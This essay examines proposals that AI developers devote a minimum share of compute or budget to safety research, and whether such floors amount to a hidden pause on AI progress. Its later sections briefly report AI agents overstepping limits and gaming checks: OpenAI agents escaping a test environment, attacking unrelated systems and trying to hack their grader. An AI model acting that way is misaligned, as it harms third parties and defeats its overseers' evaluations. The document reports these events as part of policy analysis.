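# Minimum spending on AI safety research and the charge that it is a hidden pause on AI progress

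## What is a safety research floor, and what would make it a hidden pause?

A safety research floor is a rule or pledge that commits an AI developer to devote at least a set share of its research budget or computing power to safety research. Safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm, for instance by finding out whether a model pursues goals its developers never gave it. Capability research aims to make models more capable. Proposals for a floor concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

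The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI instead made a pledge in computing power. In 2023 it promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of keeping superintelligent AI under human direction (the economist Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). That amount was fixed, whereas a floor set as a share of current computing power would grow with the total. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 10 percent after six months.

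Some supporters call a floor a prudent investment, money a sensible company would spend anyway to keep its products safe and saleable. Others offer it as an alternative to a moratorium, since developers could keep building while safety work keeps up. Critics call it stealth deceleration, a slowdown of AI that its backers are afraid to propose openly. Accelerationists readily take this view because they think AI should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. The charge gains some plausibility because some people who favour floors are also pause advocates, who openly want frontier development halted or greatly slowed.

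### Where the computing power goes

The AI industry calls computing power "compute" and measures it in chips and hours of use. Gan divides a frontier company's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to do harm. The rest runs existing models for customers, answering questions, writing code and doing other paid work. This third use is customer compute, or external inference, where "inference" means running a trained model.

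Capability research, safety research and serving customers all draw on the same chips. In a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". An hour of chip time spent on safety research therefore neither earns revenue nor advances the frontier. Outsiders can't easily tell how companies split the pool. Gan's model starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of an unregulated company that uses 66 percent for capability research. According to Gan, one frontier company's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure does not separate capability work from the other uses.

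In Gan's starting split, capability research gets 50 percent of all compute, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. A floor of 25 percent would require moving another 20 points to safety research. If those points come from customers, their share falls to 25 percent and new models arrive when they would have anyway. If they come from capability research, its share falls to 30 percent, and customers notice nothing at first, but better models arrive later. The same floor can therefore slow capability progress or leave it unchanged, depending on whose compute is cut.

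The size of a floor also depends on what the percentage is measured against. Research uses 55% of all compute in this example, so a floor of a third of research compute would take about 18% of the total, less than a floor of a quarter of all compute.

A company under a floor would also be tempted to call its capability research safety research. The label would often be partly true. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that most research is probably a mixture of the two. It proposes transparent safety compute, which is reserved for safety research and comes with a requirement to publish the code and results by default. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the work and give the findings to its competitors.

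### Pauses, pacing, licences and tests

A pause, or moratorium, halts the building of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a halt of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its later appeal went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed that appeal, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Both appeals made their demands openly.

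A floor does not require such a halt. A developer that spends the required share on safety research may use the rest to train whatever it likes. But as the required share rises, less is left for training, and the floor becomes more like a pause. AI Futures Project argues that requiring a company to use all its compute to serve customers amounts to a pause on capabilities, because none is left for training. A safety floor close to 100 percent would have much the same effect, apart from any capability gains that came from the safety work.

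Pacing, a newer and looser term, means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable, without necessarily halting it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines it as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. By that definition, pacing is a goal and a floor is one possible way to pursue it. People can adopt a floor for other reasons, and they can pace AI in other ways, such as by forbidding companies to use their newest models for research.

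Licensing and pre-release testing apply to particular models, while a safety research floor applies to a company's budget. Under a licensing system, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. The United States came close to this in mid-2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a third. Pre-release testing requires a model to undergo safety evaluations before the public can use it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make such checks mandatory, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company could meet a generous floor and still release a dangerous model, or pass every test with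 no safety research budget.

### From 2023 to late 2026

Bengio and colleagues proposed the one-third minimum in October 2023. The argument over slowing AI shifted on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In August, AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares for safety and customer compute. On 29 September, six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 10 November, Lifland called for audited reports of how companies divide their compute. On 17 November, Dean and Larsen published a plan to cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of total compute. On 19 November, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25%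 compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposed a floor tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains no floor and no number. It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In effect, it asks for the ability to slow down and leaves the decision to use it for later. Nolan noted that the letter asks no company to slow down immediately, and quoted Peter Wildeford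 of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause."

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the public list, recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of whom withheld their names. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

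Those are small fractions of the companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. The signatories' seniority partly makes up for their small numbers. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

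The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause. Their colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. thezvi admired the letter's choice of "pacing" over older words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and thought the phrase about "emerging risks" was deliberately and rightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger far graver than the letter suggests, called the same phrase mealy-mouthed. Neither was accusing the drafters of hiding a pause, but suspicious readers can read the aim they fear most into wording that people with such different aims could all sign.

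### Three tests for the charge

A hidden pause, which some critics call a "backdoor pause", is a measure that slows AI, and whose backers intend it to slow AI but present it as something else. Most critics would count a marked slowdown as a pause. The charge therefore makes three claims, each needing different evidence, and it holds only if all three are true.

*Does the floor slow capability progress?* Gan measures delay as how many months later a company reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the floor. This is a sensible measure because a slowed company may still be speeding up in absolute terms. In the example above, capability research fell from 50 points of compute to 30. With total compute doubling every six months, capability research would have as many chips as before in under five months, but would still be behind where it would have been without the floor.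 A floor causes no delay if it is below what the company already spends on safety.

*Do supporters of a floor want it to slow AI progress?* A supporter can expect a delay without wanting one. thezvi urges AI companies to move resources into safety work, believes this would serve their own interests, and adds that if it slowed capabilities a bit, that would be "totally fine". On this view, a delay is an acceptable side effect. One way to tell whether a supporter wants the delay is to ask if they would still back the floor when all the chips it required were taken from serving customers and no model was delayed. A supporter who would lose interest in that case wanted the delay.

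*Do they conceal that aim?* This question applies only to supporters who want to slow AI. AI Futures Project plainly does, but it put the word "pace" in the title of its proposal, so it isn't concealing the aim, whatever effect its compute floors would have on frontier AI development. It is harder to judge a supporter who never mentions slowing AI, because he may be hiding the aim or may just be talking about the part of the proposal that his audience cares about. It would be evidence of concealment if he told allies one thing about this aim and legislators another.

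Critics sometimes allege a different hidden motive, regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to favor themselves over rivals. A company that backed a floor because smaller competitors could not afford it would be engaged in regulatory capture, but it would not necessarily want AI to go slower and might want its own AI development to go faster.

The three answers can differ, as an invented case shows. A country requires its only large developer, which starts from Gan's split, to use 15 percent of its compute for safety research. The company takes the additional ten percentage points from capability research, and its next model is three months late. The legislator who wrote the law expected customers to bear the cost and didn't want a delay, but told the chamber in advance that one was possible. This floor slows AI, but the delay was neither intended nor hidden.

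Now suppose that the company takes the ten points from customers and the model arrives on time, but the legislator had privately told a friend that the bill was the closest thing to a moratorium that could pass, while speaking in public only of product safety. In this case the legislator wanted a slowdown and hid that motive, but no slowdown happened. The charge would be fully true only if the same case included both the hidden motive and a late model. A late model alone doesn't show that anyone wanted the delay.

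## When does a floor slow AI progress?

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 35 to serve customers. This split is close to what outsiders know of real companies. Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. By Anthropic's own rough count, about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, or around 4 percent of its total compute. If a law set a floor of 25 percent of all compute, the company in the example would need another 20 units for safety research.

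If the 20 units come from customers' compute, capability research keeps its 60 and no model is delayed. Customers drop from 35 units to 15, which probably means higher prices or tighter usage limits. If total compute triples every year, getting them back to 35 takes about nine months. If the 20 units come from capability research instead, it falls to 40, and total compute must grow by a factor of 1.5 before it has 60 again. With yearly tripling, that takes ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months.

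After that, the gap stays the same. Research compute under the floor keeps tripling, and on any given day it equals what the company would have had 4.4 months earlier without the floor. A constant share delays the growth of research compute once but cannot stop it while the total keeps growing. To keep adding to the delay, lawmakers would have to raise the floor every year.

Tripling each year is a fair middle estimate of compute growth. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Autumn 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that spending on compute is growing 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times a year at Anthropic. The company in the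 example makes up its lost research compute in 3.5 months if its compute grows fourfold a year, and in 5.3 months if it grows 2.5-fold.

The same floor would cause a longer delay if compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, and that once the two companies use most of that supply, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. If compute only doubled each year, cutting research from 60 units to 40 would cause a seven-month delay.

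### How much customers can pay

The company in the example uses 35 units to serve customers. Moving all of them to safety research would meet a floor of 40 percent at most, and the company could then serve no customers. Real companies may have less room. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that serving paying customers made up no more than 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Taking 20 points from that share would leave at most 7.

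The sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up for a company under no restraint leaves even less room for a floor. It puts 64 percent of compute into capability research, 19 percent into serving customers, and another 2 percent into serving customers whose sessions feed back into training. That 2 percent counts toward capability, bringing the total to 66. Research with little effect on capability gets 4 percent, and the rest is misuse monitoring and idle chips. Even if the whole 4 percent counted as safety research, a 25 percent floor would require 21 more points, as much as all the compute used to serve customers. Such a company could not meet the floor without cutting capability research, unless it stopped selling its product.

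If free to choose, companies would probably cut the compute that serves customers as far as they could before cutting capability research. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that its strategy puts frontier research first. Gan infers that Anthropic already turns away paying customers to keep chips in research, and so values an hour of compute spent on research above the revenue that hour would earn. Competition also gives companies a reason to protect research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing for commercial leadership and finds that September's White House accord would not slow them, because it leaves each free to choose how much compute goes to capability research. A safety floor with no limit on capability research leaves them the same freedom.

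### What the sum leaves out

The calculation above counts only chips, but progress also depends on better methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in algorithms have historically added a further two- to sixfold gain in performance each year. The floor would slow these gains, because better methods come from capability research, which would have a third fewer chips. If the gains were unaffected, the company would make up its lost third of research compute in about two to three months instead of 4.4.

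Gan also leaves out the effect on revenue by taking the growth of compute as given. A company that cuts the compute serving its customers from 35 units to 15 has less revenue to buy next year's chips, so a floor met with customers' compute could still slow capability research a year or two later. This is the most serious reason to doubt the claim that taking compute from customers causes no delay.

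Safety research can also speed up AI progress, because some of it makes models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes that putting 25 percent of compute into safety research would help capabilities as much as putting an extra 5 percent into capability research. At that one-in-five rate, the company in the example has the equivalent of 61 units working on capability before the floor. If the extra safety compute comes from serving customers, the company has 65 after the floor, and its models arrive slightly sooner. If it comes from capability research, the company has 45, and the setback shrinks from 4.4 months to 3.3.

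Then there is the help that AI gives to AI research. This seems as if it should magnify any delay, because a slowed company has to work with weaker assistants for longer. Gan's model includes the effect. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The speed of progress at any moment is

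φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total compute, x is the share of it in capability research, and F is the capability reached so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term φ(F) is the help that a model of that capability gives to research, which rises tenfold over the period. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed. The customer share and the safety share do not appear anywhere in the expression, so moving chips from customers to safety cannot change the date on which any capability arrives. That is built into the model as an assumption, and it holds only so far as safety research adds nothing to capability and lost revenue does not reduce K.

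When capability research does give up compute, and its share drops from x₀ to a constant x, a capability that would have arrived in month T₀ arrives in month T instead:

e^(γT) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here γ is half the growth rate of compute. Gan assumes that compute grows somewhat faster than the tripling above. At that rate, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period from month 18 to month 22.1. Without growth in compute, the same cut would delay it by 7.5 months.

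φ has dropped out of the second formula. Each level of capability takes a certain amount of accumulated research effort to reach, and the contribution of AI assistants is already in the full-speed dates. So the feedback does not lengthen the delay in months. What it does is make each month matter more towards the end. At full speed the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes 3, and by the formula a company with half the usual research share is still short of the midpoint when its unslowed twin finishes.

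The formula also shows how the 4.4 months should be understood. The delay starts at nothing, grows as the company works its way up the scale, and approaches the setback in the compute path without ever exceeding it. For the company with 60 units in capability research, with compute tripling yearly and customers keeping their 35 units throughout, it gives these delays:

| Floor, percent of all compute | Units left for capability research | Delay at the end of an 18-month takeoff | Most the delay could ever reach |
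|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| 25 | 40 | 2.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 40 | 25 | 5.9 months | 9.6 months |
| 50 | 15 | 9.7 months | 15 months |
| 60 | 5 | 19 months | 27 months |
| 65 | 0 | no end | no limit |

As the floor rises, the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the floor from 10 to 25 percent adds two months, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds nine.

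### The 70/25/5 split

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed a floor as part of a package of rules to lower the risk of catastrophe. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The rules would take effect in earnest around the time AI fully automates software engineering, which the group's members expect between 2027 and 2030.

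The two minimums together would restrict capability research more than either would alone. A 25 percent safety minimum leaves 75 percent of compute free, so the company in the example could maintain its capability research by taking compute from customers. A 70 percent customer minimum leaves 30 percent for all research. Together, they cut capability research in the example from 60 units to 5. In a footnote, AI Futures Project says the customer minimum would be enough to pace the frontier by itself, and so would the safety minimum "if it were set high enough". It recommends both as a balance between feasibility and safety.

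AI Futures Project ran the split through its own forecasting model, counting the capability gains from safety research as another 5 percent, but it plots the resulting delays in charts and gives no figures in its text. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that a milder version, which leaves 7.7 percent for capability research, stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. Applying the same formula to the split gives a delay of about 10 months if the gains from safety research are counted, for a total of 10 percent, and about 15 months if they are not.

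AI Futures Project criticizes any constant split because it adds most of its extra time early, when models are weaker. The group would rather have that time near the end, when the danger is greater and the models could help more with safety research. In the formula, too, the delay builds up early and then levels off.

For now, the group suggests a much smaller trial safety floor of 5 to 20 percent. It would start near 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of the money on capabilities. The company in the example already meets a 5 percent floor. A 20 percent floor would delay the end of takeoff by less than two months if all the extra safety money came from capability research.

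Dean and Larsen's plan limits capability research rather than setting a floor for safety research. Cutting capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent would set its compute growth back by 13 months if total compute triples yearly. Most of the freed chips would go to serving customers, whose share would rise to 51 percent. A company can therefore slow down a great deal while its safety research grows by much less than its sales.

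### Which source is cheaper

Gan mainly asks whether the chips for safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but may reduce service to customers only up to a limit and may not delay any capability by more than 12 months. Customers lose something either way, because cutting capability research delays both better AI models and the release of chips that capability research will no longer need once it is finished.

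The answer therefore depends on how useful those chips will be. If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period, delay would hurt them more than giving up compute now, so the safety compute should come from their share. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well. In Gan's example where customers can use 95 percent, all of the safety compute should come from their share. In another, where they can use no more than the 45 percent they started with, the best constant split cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 40.7 percent and delays progress by a little over a month.

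The threshold is not fixed. When a company spends more than 64 percent of its compute on capability research, losing a percentage point of it causes so little delay that the company should take compute for safety from research rather than from customers, however much customers could use later. Anthropic may be past that point, since paying customers get so little of its compute, though the rest also covers free users, internal use and some safety work. In Gan's model a floor can cause no delay, but Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that its extra safety compute should come from capability research, which would slow progress.

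In the model, safety research that takes all its compute from customer use cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller, without delaying AI progress. The 51 percent result comes from a schedule that puts more than a third of all compute into safety at the start and lets the share fall to 5 percent by the midpoint of the capability scale, on the reasoning that early knowledge protects every later AI system. A flat floor with the same loss to customers would put about 15 percent of compute into safety and leave the risk at 58 percent.

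Nobody measured any of these probabilities. The 75 percent comes from a worked example for which AI Futures Project picked illustrative numbers. In the same example, risk falls to about 40 percent under outside risk assessment. Gan treats that figure as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which makes safety research powerful in the model. The model also assumes that half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger continues, a constant rule at the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. The results are best read as a comparison of policies under one set of assumptions.

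On that reading, the results separate the effect of funding safety research from the effect of cutting capability research, which the charge of a hidden pause treats as one. In Gan's base case, which assumes a modest loss to customers, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Someone who accepts these assumptions and cares only about safety therefore has little reason to want the delay. With a much larger allowance for lost services, the cuts lower the risk by a further 9 to 16 points, which would give that person a reason to want it.

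Adding a rival changes the numbers more than the pattern. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign competitor that keeps racing, and puts the risk at 80 percent if nobody slows down. A 25 percent safety floor paid for by customers lowers the risk to 57 percent, and the same floor with capability research held at 5 percent lowers it to 41 percent. A 12-month pause in which every chip serves customers, leaving none for safety research, lowers it only to 71 percent, and the leading country loses its lead. These figures assume that the danger passes once one country finishes. If the follower's project stays dangerous, the risk is 99 percent even with the customer-funded floor, which then has almost no effect.

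Slowing down can do harm. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, the floors that stretch takeoff to 30 months would raise the risk by about 5 points, according to Gan, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. A floor that customers pay for would not change the risk.

### How much delay makes a pause

For scale, these delays can be compared with the delay from a measure that its backers openly call a speed limit. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to help build the next ones. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about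 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and he stresses that these figures are medians with wide ranges.

Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version. Lifland expects delays of about two and four weeks if companies kept to that throughout takeoff. Holding up one large training run for six weeks while other research continues would delay AI progress by only two or three days.

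The last stage in Lifland's forecast is roughly the end of Gan's takeoff period, so the two can be compared loosely, though the models differ. In the example, a 25 percent floor taken entirely from capability research delays that stage by 2.6 months, somewhat less than Amodei's waiting period would. A 10 percent floor delays it by about two weeks. The 70/25/5 split delays it by 10 to 15 months, several times as long as the waiting period would.

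The critics' case is stronger when a floor is compared with an actual halt, such as the six months or more that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for. Chips keep piling up during a halt, so a company restarts with more of them and regains some of the lost time. Gan gives a formula for this. For the company in the example, a six-month halt at the start of the takeoff period delays the end of it by only 2.8 months, almost exactly as much as a 25 percent floor does when the money comes out of capability research. A year's halt delays it by 6.1 months, and a 40 percent floor by 5.9. Although the final delays are similar, a six-month halt makes the next few models the full six months late, while a floor hardly delays them at first.

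If a pause means that capability research stops, a safety floor is a pause only when it and the customers' share together take all the compute. In the example, that requires a 65 percent floor if customers keep their 35 units. The 70/25/5 split falls 5 points short of that and is a severe slowdown. If a pause means losing as much time as the 2023 letter's six-month pause would have, a floor of about 25 percent or more is a pause, provided that all the added safety compute comes from capability research. A 10 percent floor is not a pause in this sense, wherever the compute comes from. Neither is a 25 percent floor met with customers' compute, so long as customers use enough for the company to take 20 units from them and the company can still afford next year's chips.

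## Why do some call a floor prudent investment?

Someone can support a floor on safety research spending without wanting to delay AI. On this view, companies spend too little on safety research even for the industry's own good, and a minimum share would make up the shortfall.

### The one-third proposal

The best-known statement of this case is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. It first appeared in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and the journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

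In one sentence, Bengio and colleagues call on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to the funding for capabilities. The appeal has no legal force, and it measures the share in money, while most later proposals measure it in compute. The paper gives no calculation for the one-third figure, and "comparable" is loose, since a company that spent a third on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities.

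The paper lists many kinds of work the money could fund, including overseeing models that produce false but convincing output, making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, and testing for dangerous capabilities. Any company that sells software to banks or hospitals would want some of this anyway. Because the list is broad, a company can count more of its existing work towards its third.

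Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. They argued that safety needed its own money and people because bigger models, which often fix capability problems, would not fix safety problems by themselves. They also argued that more effort should bring progress, since few researchers had tried, and that preparing too early would do far less harm than preparing too late.

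None of this requires a slowdown, and the paper does not ask for a pause. It does say that governments must be ready to license the most capable future models and, if worrying capabilities appear, to halt their development until adequate protections exist. The paper asks for these powers openly and separately from the budget share. Bengio and his co-author Stuart Russell had also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause seven months earlier, so neither was hiding any sympathy for one. The paper treats safety research partly as a way to avoid harsher measures. It warns that if making AI safe stays too difficult, governments will need "extreme governance measures" to stop companies from cutting corners.

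Requiring a company to spend a third of its research budget on safety could still slow it down. The company in the earlier example uses 65 of its 100 units of compute for research, including 5 for safety. If compute is a proxy for money and the research total stays at 65, safety research gets about 22 units and capability research falls from 60 to 43. If compute triples every year, that sets capability research back about three and a half months. To keep capability research at 60 units, the company would have to raise safety research to 30 and cut the compute that serves customers from 35 to 10. The paper does not discuss which of these should happen.

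The figure spread quickly. VentureBeat reported it the week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. That same autumn the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, asked leading developers for a minimum spending commitment of one third. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao signed both texts, so the second is not independent support for the number. In 2026 Gan still cited the proposal as a forerunner of the compute floors.

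Gan's model offers some reassurance to anyone who has to pick a number without good evidence. Among the constant spending shares tested, choosing one before knowing how productive safety research will be is only slightly worse than choosing one afterwards. This does not hold when safety work also advances capability, because that changes the cost of each share.

### Who gains from safety research

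Even a sensible company may do too little safety research, because it pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose each of five companies could fund a $10 million project that would reduce every company's expected losses by $4 million. A company that acted alone would spend $10 million to save itself $4 million, but if all five acted, each would save $20 million for the same $10 million. No company has a reason to go first, though all would gain from a rule that made everyone pay. Dario Amodei's strategy for Anthropic relies on benefits spreading in this way. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies could adopt safety methods once someone publishes them.

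But the arithmetic works only if the five projects are different and all succeed, and a floor guarantees neither. If all five companies pay for the same study, each spends $10 million to gain $4 million. A company can also choose work that mainly helps its own products. A duty to publish, which AI Futures Project wants, would stop companies from keeping useful findings to themselves, but it wouldn't ensure that their findings are useful. Gan points out that extra safety compute adds relatively little if most safety knowledge comes from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the hardest problems in time.

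A fixed share measures spending rather than results. Two of the paper's other proposals come closer to measuring results. One is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a solution once somebody has developed it. The other is the safety case, in which a developer must show with evidence that its model's risks stay within agreed limits. A floor makes more sense alongside a test like the safety case than in place of one.

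Competition is another reason for a common minimum. Bengio and colleagues write that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take the risk. If the company in the example moves 20 units from capability research to safety and its rival does not, it ends up 4.4 months behind. If a law requires both to do so, they stay level. The company that was already careful gains most because it has less to change. A developer with 20 percent of its compute in safety needs 5 more points to reach a 25 percent floor, while one with 4 percent needs 21.

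On this argument, a floor removes the penalty for being careful by delaying every company. If the compute for safety research comes from serving customers instead of developing new models, the floor keeps a careful company from losing sales to a rival with more computing capacity to sell. A supporter who cares only about fairness between companies should accept either version. A national floor doesn't apply to foreign competitors, however, so it evens out competition only among domestic companies.

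Amodei thinks competition can reward care even without a law, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That may work for practices recruits can see, but they can't see a safety budget that nobody publishes. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubts that voluntary restraint can work at all, because Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests conflict. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them, and if that is right, a spending floor needs to be set by law.

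Supporters also say safety helps products sell. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," Reese said, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Safety research can also get products out sooner. Bengio and colleagues note that tests for dangerous capabilities sometimes miss them, so decisions that rely on those tests need large safety margins. Better tests would allow smaller margins, so a company could release models it would otherwise have held back.

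If safety sells, though, companies should pay for it without a floor. So far, customers don't seem to be waiting for more safety work before they buy. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve while using around 4 percent of its compute for safety.

The claim that safety sells also conflicts with the claim that its benefits go to others, unless the two describe different work. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, and the seller keeps that money. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for research that makes a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, since it gets that protection whichever supplier it uses. Only this second kind of work needs a spending floor. Under a definition as broad as the 2023 paper's, a company could fill much of its quota with the first kind, which it already had good commercial reasons to do.

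### What became of voluntary pledges

In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily promised safety research 20 percent of the compute it had at the time. If its compute tripled every year after that, the promised amount would have been less than 1 percent of its total by mid-2026.

OpenAI seems not to have delivered even that. In May 2024, it disbanded the team meant to use the compute when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge did not oblige OpenAI to publish how much compute the team received, so outsiders learned of the shortfall from people who had left or who spoke anonymously.

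Later disclosures give little detail. The most specific is Anthropic's rough count that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. That share would have to rise five- to sixfold to reach a third. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 proposal counted money, and a company with many safety researchers who use modest amounts of compute would score higher by that measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks, but effort can mean staff time, money or chips. The estimates Gan collects for OpenAI do not separate out safety.

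Outsiders could check some of this. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder.

### From investment to pacing

Amodei had long presented safety as something on which companies could compete, but in September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the risks required "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was a break-in, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which a swarm of the company's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm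 could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Supporters of a floor argue that safety research lacks money and chips. Amodei adds that it also lacks time. Researchers can't study a model before it exists, and some studies take months no matter how many chips are available. If each new model arrives before anyone understands the last one, a bigger budget helps only up to a point.

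Amodei writes that a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, he argues, and an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

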